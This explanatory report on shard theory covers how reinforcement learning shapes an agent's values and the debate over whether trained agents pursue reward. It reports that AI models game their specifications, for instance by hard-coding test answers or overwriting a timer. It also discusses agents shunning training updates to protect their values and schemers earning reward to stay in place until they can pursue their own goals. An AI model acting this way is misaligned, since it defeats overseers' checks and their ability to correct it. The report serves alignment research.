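# Shard theory on how reinforcement turns rewarded subgoals into context-bound values

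## Background: what reward does to a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring what it does. A training algorithm uses the score, called the reward, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have trained programs this way to play Go and poker, and now use it as one of the later stages in training language models. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, is an account of what this training leaves inside the learner. It addresses two questions that cannot be answered from the reward alone: what a trained agent comes to want, and whether something it first did only as a means can become an end.

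### A key, a door and a goal

The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a toy problem that can introduce the terms. It is a grid world, a simple video game played on squares, in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green goal square. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up an object, or toggle the object in front of it, which is how it opens the door. At each step it receives the direction it is facing, a seven-by-seven view showing each square's object, colour and state (such as whether a door is locked or open), and a sentence stating the mission. An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The agent receives a reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal, reduced the longer it took, and 0 for failing. It receives no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

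The agent's *policy* is its mapping from situations to probabilities of actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the view of the grid and outputs a probability for each action. The agent then samples one action from those probabilities. Before training, the probabilities are more or less arbitrary, so the agent wanders aimlessly.

The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Door Key gives only one reward, so the return from any moment in a successful episode is that reward, discounted for the delay. A *value estimate* is the learner's prediction of the return from a given state, assuming it keeps acting as it does now. For an agent that has learned the task, the estimate is modest when the key is across the room and the door is locked, and it rises once the agent has the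 key. The *reward prediction error* is the difference between the actual return and the estimate, and many algorithms learn by reducing it.

*Credit assignment* is the part of learning that determines which earlier actions or computations a reward strengthens. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) illustrates the problem with a cook who completes a whole recipe before tasting the dish and, if it tastes bad, has to work out which step went wrong. The Door Key agent has the same problem when it succeeds. It reaches the green square after dozens of moves, some essential and some pointless, and receives a single reward for all of them.

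### The policy-gradient update

The simplest algorithm for adjusting a policy directly is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. After each episode it changes the network as follows, in the form given by Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix what it computes. $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales how far one update moves them.
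- $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $a_k$ is the action that the agent took there, and $T$ is the last step of the episode.
- $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that action in that state. The expression $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is a direction: it points the way to change the weights so that the same action becomes more probable in the same state.
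- $G_k$ is the return from step $k$ onwards, $r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$, where each $r$ is the reward at one step.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The extra $\gamma^{k-1}$ in front of $G_k$ likewise shrinks the contribution of later steps.

For each action the agent took, the learning algorithm finds the change that would make the agent take that action more often, and applies it in proportion to the return that followed. A positive return makes the episode's actions more probable, and a negative return makes them less probable.

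In Door Key, if the agent fails, every $G_k$ is zero and nothing changes. An agent that never completes the full sequence of key, door and goal by chance therefore never learns any part of it, which is why the Farama Foundation warns that sparse reward makes the environment hard for classical algorithms. If the agent succeeds, everything it did becomes more probable, including any useless turns it made in a corner. $G_k$ leaves out any reward that came before the action, and within a single episode that is nearly all the credit assignment REINFORCE does. The rest comes from repetition across episodes. Every successful episode with a locked door includes picking up the key, while few include those particular turns, which also waste time and so lower the reward. This process is slow, and *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a paper on delayed reward, still describes the weak and noisy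 signal that a late reward gives to early decisions as a long-standing obstacle.

In a common refinement, the algorithm multiplies by $G_k - b(s_k)$ instead of $G_k$, where the baseline $b(s_k)$ is usually the value estimate for that state. The update then depends on how much better or worse things went than expected. The average update stays the same, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1 and a term that is equal for every action cancels out, but individual updates become less noisy. Failures now affect the update as well. If the agent unlocks the door, so that its value estimate is high, and then wanders until time runs out, the difference is negative and the wandering becomes less probable.

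In both versions, the reward is a multiplier that sets the size and direction of a change to the weights, and the Door Key agent does not observe it. Textbooks nevertheless describe the agent as seeking reward. Murphy, for example, writes that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. This is a fine description of the problem the designer has posed, but Turner has argued that in general it does not describe the motives of the trained network.

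### Two meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the return expected from it. Shard theorists mostly use the word in something closer to its everyday sense, to mean a learned motivation that influences an agent's decisions. Having two senses causes confusion, so this report uses "value" only for the motivation and "value estimate" for the predicted return.

An agent can have values without computing value estimates. Plain REINFORCE computes no such estimates, yet it may produce a policy that heads for the key whenever a key is in view, and that tendency is at least a candidate for a value. In actor-critic methods, the critic produces value estimates and the actor chooses actions, often as two outputs of the same network. The critic's estimates help shape the actor during training, but after training an engineer can delete the critic's output without changing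 the agent's behavior.

Other algorithms tie prediction more closely to choice. Q-learning, for instance, estimates the return from each available action, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Even so, a high estimate for holding the key is a forecast of reward, and it takes a further argument to show that the agent wants the key.

Evidence from animals matters here because Pope and Turner reason from people to machines. Subramanian and colleagues review evidence that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry something like a reward prediction error, and that signals resembling value estimates occur in many brain areas. But a brain may have several rewards, unlike the standard algorithm, which has one. Subramanian and colleagues describe a songbird experiment in which two signals seem to have trained different parts of the animal. Flashes of strobe light taught the birds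 to avoid a place but did not affect their singing, while bursts of noise changed the singing but not where the birds preferred to be.

### Language models learn to read first

The Door Key agent usually begins with random weights, so nothing in its network responds to keys as such. Any such response has to develop while the agent is already collecting rewards or failing to collect them.

Language models go through other training before reinforcement. Developers first train a model to predict text, using an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then typically tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* puts reinforcement after this instruction tuning and after the training of a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers. As Lambert (2025) describes the reinforcement step in *Reinforcement Learning from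 Human Feedback*, the model writes completions to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. The grid-world terms apply fairly well here. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, an action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the policy is the language model itself. The score commonly arrives when the answer is complete, so the credit assignment problem applies too.

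Reward has different material to work with in a language model, which has read about keys and doors, and also about exams, graders, computer games and reinforcement learning, before it receives its first reward. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* relied partly on the idea that a system early in its training has no thoughts about reward for reward to strengthen. Turner withdrew that step in a later correction, published under the name TurnTrout, because language models are already "literate" when reinforcement begins and may well have such thoughts from the start.

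Some early work on shard theory already included a role for prediction, though it mainly concerned brains. Udell (2022) argued in *Shard Theory: An Overview* that reward alone is too sparse to train a randomly initialized network to much competence in a complicated world, so any highly intelligent learner must also be training itself on prediction. A person, for example, might guess what lies at the edge of vision and then look. Udell describes the two kinds of learning as running side by side throughout life, whereas in a language model most of the training on prediction comes before reinforcement. This makes a language model a rather different test of the theory from a child or a maze-running program.

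### Where shard theory came from

Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. By Turner's account, they worked out the theory in early 2022, after becoming dissatisfied with the standard arguments in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Those arguments were about what *the* goal of an advanced AI would be, and Turner and Pope saw no good reason to assume it would have only one.

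They set out the theory in a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong. The series page, *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), is dated 14 July 2022 and lists twelve posts, with Charles Foster and Logan Smith as the other two authors. The opening post, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", argues for studying how people acquire their values. The fifth is *Reward is not the optimization target*. The sixth, "The shard theory of human values", contains the main statement of the theory and appeared in early September; the last followed in December. Introducing an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan described the theory as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

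According to shard theory, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more likely to run again in similar situations. Over many rewards, this builds up separate influences on the agent's decisions, called shards, each active in its own context. The agent therefore ends up with many values, attached to the things and situations that accompanied reward, and reward itself need not be one of them. Since the steps toward a reward also accompany it, an agent may come to want for its own sake something it once used only as a means.

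CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from October 2022, gives an example in which reward shapes a person's behaviour without the person having to pursue it. Someone sees a friend smile, which triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, the resulting "friendship-shard" inclines the person towards spending time together again.

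Shard theory was still unfinished in 2022. Udell called it a research program that aimed to predict which values a learner will acquire from a given schedule of rewards, and thought it would probably fail, as most such attempts do. The Door Key grid world illustrates the problem. If two agents are trained until they succeed every time, then put in a room where the door is already open and the key is useless, one might walk straight to the green square while the other fetches the key first. The two could have behaved identically and earned the same rewards throughout training, so their scores would not reveal the difference. Even the detour would not show what the second agent values, since it might want the key or might only be repeating a routine that had always worked.

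## Reward as a reinforcer and reward as a goal

An agent might come to want reward itself, but Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward usually won't be the main thing it wants. Much of shard theory depends on this claim, because an agent that wanted only reward would have a single goal, and there would be little need for a theory of how multiple goals form and interact.

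Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. The definition depends only on behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it.

In Door Key, the agent gets reward only by reaching the green square, so watching the agent in this environment would never show whether it is a reward optimizer. An experimenter would have to add something like a lever away from the square that gives the full reward, and make sure the agent knew what the lever did.

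### Three claims

Turner makes three claims about reward that are easy to run together.

The first is that trained agents do not pursue reward simply by definition. Reward only scales the update to the network, so it takes a further argument to show that the updated network seeks reward. Turner had believed the textbook picture of reward-seeking agents throughout a PhD on the subject. Earlier writing on alignment had already distinguished the signal used to train an agent from the goal the agent pursues, and several researchers replied to Turner that the point was old. Turner thought few of them had absorbed it, and later described a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximization as the default result of reinforcement learning. Turner accepts that an agent could be defined to maximize reward, as is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans for the highest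 total reward, but doubts that any practical training method approaches it.

The second claim is that reward functions do not specify goals. Turner thinks a reward of 1 for each piece of trash in the can is better understood as part of a reinforcement schedule, which builds trash-recognizing and trash-grabbing routines, than as a measure of how good the outcome is. Reward shaping fits this reading. An engineer might give the Door Key agent a small reward for picking up the key, just to get learning started, without thinking that keys matter. Similarly, when returns are compared with a baseline, a return of 0.6 makes an action *less* probable if the value estimate was 0.8, even though 0.6 is a good result on the designer's scale. The designer may still have chosen the numbers to rank outcomes, but Turner's claim is about their effect on the learner. The practical advice that follows is to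 ask what a given schedule would build instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

The third claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner allowed that they might develop weaker, secondary values concerning reward, and he held the underlying model tentatively. The prediction could be wrong even if the other two claims are right, because a process that only reinforces could still reinforce the pursuit of reward. Most of the dispute has been about this claim.

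### The robot and the button

Turner's main example is a robot that collects trash. A person presses a button whenever the robot drops trash in the can, and each press triggers an update to the robot's network. The network is presumably processing the room around it as it works, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would. Pressing the button would make it more inclined to press again, but nothing in its history has made it want that. Its history has made it want trash in the can, and it would put away less trash if it spent its days pressing the button.

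The argument has four premises:

1. An update strengthens what was active in the learner when it acted.
2. Early in training, thoughts about reward are mostly not active.
3. Other motives, tied to whatever went along with reward, therefore form first.
4. Once the agent understands reward, those motives lead it to avoid becoming a reward optimizer.

The robot might press the button by accident while still exploring, and the resulting update would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner proposed keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it does. Pope added that a clever robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, which would be power-seeking without reward as a goal.

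### What an update strengthens

The original version of *Reward is not the optimization target* stated the first premise as a rule that reward reinforces the "antecedent computations" that led to it. Turner withdrew this rule in November 2022 as not true in general. The revised text describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

A very small policy shows the difference. Suppose the robot has one decision, whether to grab, and two internal features. Let $x_1$ be 1 when it detects trash and $x_2$ be 1 when it predicts a button press, with both 0 otherwise. It grabs with probability $p = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the robot grabs and a return $G$ follows, REINFORCE changes each weight by

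$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, G\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

The weight on an inactive feature does not grow, and Turner's argument depends on this. But if both features were active, both weights grow by the same amount, even if $w_2$ was zero and the prediction of a button press had no influence on the decision to grab. Turner allowed for something like this in the pizza example, where credit assignment could connect the thought that pizza will be rewarding to the movements of eating it and so create a new motive.

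Larger networks complicate the premise further, because the update also changes the weights that produce the features and can turn faint, accidental features into useful ones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, raised this point in the comments on the essay, asking how the language model GPT-3 started to process the meaning of words if learning could only strengthen thoughts that already existed. Turner agreed that the original wording had been imprecise or wrong for reasons like this.

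At most, the premise describes a tendency. Turner thinks networks learn most easily by building on concepts they already have, so an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals. That seems plausible, and theoretical work on which behaviors a network learns fastest gives it some support. But this tendency can only make reward-directed motives slower to appear than others, not rule them out.

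### What is active when reward arrives

Turner considers why an early agent would not think "if putting trash away leads to reward, grab it". Turner responds by asking why an agent in a blue room would not think "if putting trash away leads to a blue wall, grab it". Both thoughts fit the training history, and Turner sees no reason to single out the one about reward.

The comparison works less well for an agent that has a concept of reward than for one that doesn't. The wall is blue whether the robot succeeds or fails, so when reward is measured against a baseline, the wall color's influence on the robot's choices rises after successes and falls after failures. An accurate prediction of the button press would keep gaining influence because it distinguishes successes from failures.

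Turner gave Christiano a better reason to expect the early agent to think about its task. In his example, an agent in a maze receives updates that favor moving right when the exit is on the right and disfavor it when a wall is there. The network has to distinguish exits from walls to act on those updates, but it does not have to represent where the computer stores the reward. This seems right for a randomly initialized network in a simple maze. Actor-critic agents are a harder case, because the critic predicts future reward at every step, often using the same network as the actor. Such an agent has some thoughts about reward, although predicting how much is coming is still much less than understanding reward as something it could get by other means.

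People are another awkward case, since Turner accepted that some of them care about reward for its own sake. He called this the best remaining evidence that trained agents could. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, he wrote that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If pleasure were the brain's reward, most people would nearly meet the definition of a reward optimizer, at least where pizza is concerned. Turner doubted that pleasure and reward are the same, but did not claim to know how they are related.

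### The argument from selection

A simple argument against Turner's view does not depend on what the agent is thinking. Training searches for policies that get a lot of reward, and a policy that pursues reward will get a lot of it, so training should tend to find policies that pursue reward.

Turner replied that the same argument gives a false conclusion about evolution. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes through themselves and their relatives, but it did not produce organisms that pursue it. The inference from "we select for X" to "we get something that pursues X" is therefore invalid in general, and anyone who applies it to reward needs a further reason.

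The essay also replies more specifically that selection supports anything both necessary and sufficient for reward as much as it supports reward itself. Suppose that in training the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches the goal, and that the goal is the only red object around. Three policies, one pursuing reward, one pursuing the goal and one pursuing red objects, would then earn exactly the same return in every episode, so selection based on return could not favor the one that pursues reward.

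Christiano rejected the comparison with evolution as weak evidence. Human brains seem to contain much more than reinforcement learning, and people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which further selection would presumably strengthen. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to work with. In that respect they resemble Turner's robot before it understands the button, so the example is weaker evidence about a learner that already knows what reward is. It is still a counterexample to the inference that selecting for something must produce a mind that pursues it, but it does not show how often selection for reward would produce a reward optimizer.

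Christiano's objection to the more specific reply is stronger. Reward and the task almost never match exactly, unless the designers take extraordinary care. Suppose the person with the button presses it whenever the floor looks clean, and in one room out of twenty the quickest way to make it look clean is to push the trash behind a sofa. A robot that always puts trash in the can will then get slightly less reward per hour than one that aims at button presses. Christiano thinks that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, and that the higher score is a strong reason to expect training to find that policy.

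Turner answered that a higher score explains why an outcome *should* happen but not what causes it to happen. That is true, but the sofa case does include the causes. The robot eventually tries the sofa, gets its reward sooner than usual, and the update makes that behavior more common. The case doesn't show that the robot must end up wanting button presses, since wanting the floor to *look* clean would earn the same reward. Each further mismatch between reward and task eliminates some of these rival motives, and Turner noted that varied training might favor thinking about reward because doing so is useful on every task. So selection is neutral between reward and a correlate only if the correlate matches reward exactly on everything the agent encounters in training.

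### Convergence theorems and exploration

Some algorithms come with proofs that they converge to an optimal policy, one that gets as much reward as possible. Value iteration is the example in *Reward is not the optimization target*. It keeps a table with a value estimate for every state and repeatedly updates each entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

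Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ next. A large reward raises the estimate for the states next to it, then for their neighbors, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1,000 that is certain to arrive in fifty steps is worth about 605 now, while an ordinary life with a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth only 100. In Turner's version, the large reward comes from extremely rewarding drugs on the other side of the world, and after enough updates the optimal policy is to fly there.

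Such an agent would also press a button that gave it enough reward, however much this harmed the task. But the guarantee holds only if the algorithm takes every state and action into account. An agent learning from experience would have to try every action in every state, and Turner pointed out that a real machine that did so would soon destroy itself. Similarly, people avoid addiction partly by never trying the drug. Turner concluded that the theorems do not apply to real agents, even in spirit.

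This argument shows that the theorems don't prove trained agents will pursue reward. It doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because the robot can discover the sofa trick during ordinary work. In the exchange with Christiano, Turner said that the claim was mostly about exploration and about agents influencing their own training. He accepted that an agent forced to trigger its own reward directly would learn to seek this. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what the agent happens to try. Developers choose a language model's prompts and sample many answers to each.

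### Would the first motives protect themselves?

Turner's last premise is that the agent can influence its own training. Turner imagined an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for getting raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry that would give it a reward of 100. If the agent understands how it learns, it can foresee that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, and that it would then get fewer raspberries. So it stays out of the maze, which prevents the update that would have changed its values.

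One commenter argued that an agent that can predict the effect of a reward on its own weights can surely predict the reward too, and that a planning program such as EfficientZero, which learns a model of its environment and searches it for high-scoring moves, would go straight for the blueberry. Steven Byrnes, who models the brain as a reinforcement learner, defended a weaker version of Turner's view. He argued that predicting a reward is different from wanting it, and that an agent whose early training happened to leave it wanting the task could deliberately avoid situations that would change that. But he thought it hard to predict whether those early rewards would leave the agent wanting the task, the reward or both. He would have added "necessarily" to Turner's statement that agents won't try to maximize reward.

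The premise can also backfire, because an agent might protect its love of raspberries by *getting* the blueberry, as another commenter noted. If training adjusts or discards agents that score badly, scoring well could be the agent's best way to keep its values. The update would then strengthen something like "get the blueberry for the sake of future raspberries". Such an agent is *reward-seeking*, a broader term for acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward, whether as an end or as a means. During training it might pass Turner's test for a reward optimizer, which is based only on choices, even though it doesn't value reward for its own sake. Self-protective motives are a reason to doubt that reward becomes a final goal, but they don't make reward-seeking behavior less likely.

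### Policy gradients and learners inside learners

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO. "Model-free" means the algorithm adjusts the policy directly from experience. A model-based system also learns to predict how its actions will affect the world, and uses those predictions to plan.

The writer Gwern argued that the claim fails even within this limit, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that contains its own learning algorithm. In Gwern's example, the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose left when trained with REINFORCE. If someone stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left forever. Turner's description fits this network well, because it has acquired a habit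 that used to be rewarded.

Suppose we train a recurrent network, which has a memory, on the same task through many swaps and let it see its past rewards. After training ends and the weights are frozen, the network makes perhaps five failed attempts after a swap before it changes levers. It has learned to infer from its past rewards which lever is rewarded now and to choose that one. REINFORCE has no built-in representation of levers or swaps, yet it has produced a network that follows the reward when it moves between levers.

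The example shows that we can't infer a trained network's motives from the form of the algorithm alone. But it depends on the network observing its rewards and on the source of reward changing repeatedly during training. The Door Key agent doesn't receive its rewards as input. The lever task also offers nothing to want except reward, so it can't show whether the recurrent network would give up a task to get reward.

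Gwern and Turner also disagreed about AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Gwern said that it plainly optimizes reward. Programs that search this way will give up territory or pieces to make a win more certain, because their reward depends only on whether they win, and enough search corrects any errors in the network's estimates. Turner replied that the search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, and that the system may be aiming at something correlated with reward, such as winning. These two goals are hard to tell apart in play because AlphaZero's reward is a record of who won. An agent that wants to win and an agent that wants reward would behave differently only if they had some way to alter that record.

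### Reward optimization and specification gaming

By 2025, language models trained on programming tasks had become known for cheating on them, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner drafted a partial admission of error but then decided that the cheating did not refute the essay. In a December 2025 reply, Turner attributed the confusion to the term "reward hacking", which has covered two different kinds of behavior since 2016.

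*Specification gaming* means earning reward through an unintended solution. For example, a model that should write a working function instead hard-codes the answers the tests check for. *Reward optimization* means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number, or by searching for the input that the reward model scores highest. The robot that pushes trash behind the sofa is gaming its specification. If it taped the button down, it would be tampering with its reward, which is the most visible kind of reward optimization.

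In 2025, Turner held that nearly all the cheating observed in language models was specification gaming, which the 2022 forecast had not ruled out. This is a fair reading of *Reward is not the optimization target*, whose definition and examples all concern the reward signal itself. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favorably, withdrew the review and later reinstated it, also accepted that reward-seeking behavior is compatible with Turner's point. He considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests a real example of such behavior.

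The border between the two is not always clear. One commenter described a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. Byrnes would call this specification gaming, because he counts the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at the room, but he admitted that there are probably edge cases. Another commenter thought that models like OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", in a sense of "task" closer to what the grader checks than to what the user meant, and that this could become dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization. With Turner's distinction, the forecast is still consistent with the cheating, but it is less reassuring than it may have sounded in 2022.

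It is also hard to test whether a model treats reward as a goal. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training data, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable way to tell these apart, and that apart from tampering there was no experimental evidence for or against reward optimization.

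### The argument Turner withdrew

In the same reply, Turner withdrew the second premise for language models, which have already read about reward when reinforcement begins. Turner had reasoned that a motive must form early in training to become the main one, as people come to care about friends and hobbies long before they hear of dopamine. The essay had briefly mentioned that pretraining would change the starting point in ways Turner had not yet analyzed.

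Without that premise, the third premise, about which motives form first, is unsupported, and the first starts to count against Turner's argument. If a model is already thinking about what the grader wants when it gets a high score, the update can strengthen that thinking along with everything else that was active.

Turner gave two more reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. First, pretraining data contains the stereotype of a clever AI that will do anything for reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI may behave that way. Second, deliberately producing a reward optimizer looks easy. A developer could instruct a language model to complete tasks to earn a numerical reward, collect the results, and train on them with the instruction removed.

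Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately trains one, and he has published criteria for what would prove him wrong. Pretraining gives a language model a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so for these models the prediction can no longer rest on the concept arriving too late to become a goal. But pretraining also supplies concepts of helpfulness, honesty and finishing a job, and these too can be active when the model gets a high score. Which concepts the updates strengthen depends on the model's reasoning in the episodes that earned reward, and that reasoning may differ between two models with the same scores.

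## Shards and the contexts that trigger them

If updates strengthen whichever concepts an agent was using when it earned reward, training in many kinds of situations should leave it with many shards. People who find the theory plausible disagree about whether the shards would stay separate as the agent became more capable. Turner has written a story in which they merge.

### What a shard is

A *shard* is a set of computations built up by similar past rewards that influences decisions when its context is present. Pope and Turner's usual example is a baby who learns to like juice. The taste of sugar triggers reward in the baby's brain, which strengthens the computations that led the baby to drink. Over many drinks, these computations accumulate into a juice-shard. They count as one shard because the same sort of reward strengthened them all, so a shard's boundaries depend on its history as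 well as on what it does now.

A *subshard* is a part of a shard with its own trigger. "If there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it" is a subshard of the juice-shard, and a tendency to look toward the fridge when thirsty could be another.

A shard can be more or less active, and its *context* consists of the internal inputs that trigger it. These can differ from the situation outside. In CHAI's example, the friendship-shard is active when a friend is nearby. Remembering the friend might also trigger it, but the friend's presence would not if the person failed to recognize the friend's face. Likewise, a Door Key agent that mistook a yellow ball for a key would be in its key context.

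Proponents of shard theory also expect most shards to concern things in the learner's model of the world, though some may concern sensations. A shard that concerns juice can respond to juice in the next room. One that concerned only sweetness would favor sugar water as much as juice.

### Bidding for plans

Several shards may be active at once, but a learner can carry out only one plan at a time. Pope and Turner describe shards as *bidding* for plans. The juice-shard bids for plans in which the baby's world model predicts juice, making the baby's planning process more likely to settle on them. It can also bid against plans without juice.

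In shard theory, a shard's "bid" is an influence on planning that past reward has shaped. The shard need not know what it is after. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to tip a baby's plans toward juice, reward will have strengthened that remembering. There is no reason to expect the shard to supply a more effective thought that the baby has never had at the right moment.

Pope and Turner don't say exactly how bids add up, which makes the account harder to test, but a simple formula can illustrate the idea:

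$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i c_i(s)\, u_i(a,s)\Big)$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing plan $a$ in situation $s$, $c_i(s)$ is how active shard $i$ is, from 0 to 1, and $u_i(a,s)$ is how strongly it favors that plan when fully active. Suppose the juice-shard gives 2 to crawling toward the juice, a social shard gives 1 to crawling toward a friendly adult, and each gives 0 to the other plan. With both shards fully active, the baby goes for the juice about 73% of the time. After a long drink, the juice-shard's activation might fall to 0.25, which would lower that figure to about 38% because the baby's internal context has changed, even though the room looks the same.

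A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would reach neither. Pope and Turner expect that learning will penalize this dithering, so the planner comes to produce fairly coherent plans from the shards' conflicting bids.

### Other ways to describe an agent

Economists often describe an agent by a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, and assume that the agent picks the option with the highest expected number. Such an agent trades juice against company at the same rate wherever it is. An agent made of shards may trade them differently in the kitchen and the playroom, even when the possible outcomes are the same. Some utility function fits any behavior, including this one, since a function can give 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. The useful claim is that a list of contextual influences would predict the agent's choices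 in new situations better than a single ranking of outcomes would.

The definition of a shard includes *habits*, which are fixed responses to cues. The baby's first rule for grabbing juice is probably a habit. A mature juice-shard works through the planner, so it can also favor an action the baby has never performed, such as pulling a chair to the counter, if the baby expects the action to lead to juice.

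Other theories divide the mind into *subagents*, each with its own goals and way of pursuing them. Pope and Turner say that shards are not full subagents. Shards share one world model and one planner, and Pope and Turner guess that most are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Some may become much more strategic. The theory is vague about the stages in between, which is awkward because its later chapters describe shards negotiating with one another.

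A *hard-wired drive* comes from the genes. Pope and Turner think genes supply the reward circuitry, the learning algorithm and a few reflexes, while shards are learned. A child would not be born with a shard for obeying authority, though its innate rewards might lead it to develop one. Innate and learned parts can be hard to separate in a single emotion. The facial expression and feeling of disgust are probably innate, but people learn the concept of disgust and many of the things that disgust them.

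### Wanting something always or only sometimes

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines wanting pretzels only when there is a bag of them nearby. Another person might want pretzels all day but come across a bag only once a week. Both would eat when they found a bag, and both would walk through a pretzel-free park in the same way, since neither could do anything there to get a pretzel.

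In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris call a motive *sparse* if the agent always has it but can act on it only in some contexts, and *context-dependent* if the agent has it only in some contexts.

In the formula above, the sparse motive has $c_i = 1$ everywhere, but in the park it gives every action the same $u_i$, so it cancels out of the probabilities. The context-dependent motive has $c_i = 0$ in the park, so it doesn't affect them either. The two motives lead to different behavior if someone in the park offers to take orders for tomorrow's pretzels. If $u_i$ is 2 for ordering and 0 for declining, and nothing else matters, the person with the sparse motive orders about 88% of the time and the person with the context-dependent motive orders half the time.

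If nobody ever took orders during training, the two would have behaved identically and earned the same rewards, so reward could not have favored either. Later behavior can also be ambiguous. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a model that schemes on behalf of animals only in conversations about animals might care about them in every conversation. To find out, a tester would have to create a situation where the motive could affect behavior but its usual trigger was missing.

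### The behavioral selection model

If narrow and broad motives can earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which of them training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris address this with a principle like natural selection, in which motives spread inside an AI if they cause behavior that gets them selected.

Mallen and Shlegeris begin with *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions, sometimes only in particular contexts. A shard would count as a cognitive pattern. A pattern has a lot of influence if it strongly affects the AI's choices across many contexts. In principle, a researcher could measure this by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change. A *motivation* is a pattern that favors actions the AI expects to lead to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behavior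 and do not assume that each motivation has its own part of the network.

To work out whether a motive would spread, they ask what it would make the AI do and then trace how those actions would affect training. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one test in ten is wrong, so a correct program fails it. An agent that wants only to write correct code will earn less reward than one that also wants to pass the faulty tests.

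Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent can do. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file where the developers record its reward. If the only way to raise the number is to pass more tests, training will strengthen the motive. If the agent can edit the file without changing the reward that the training algorithm uses, it can satisfy the motive without receiving reinforcement.

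Mallen and Shlegeris describe three classes of motive that could produce the highest-scoring behavior in this example:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to keep influencing the AI's behavior once it is in use, or want something that closely causes this, such as reward. They want it for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want something that this influence would allow them to bring about, such as a long-term project of their own. They pursue reward because it helps them stay in place until they can act on that goal.
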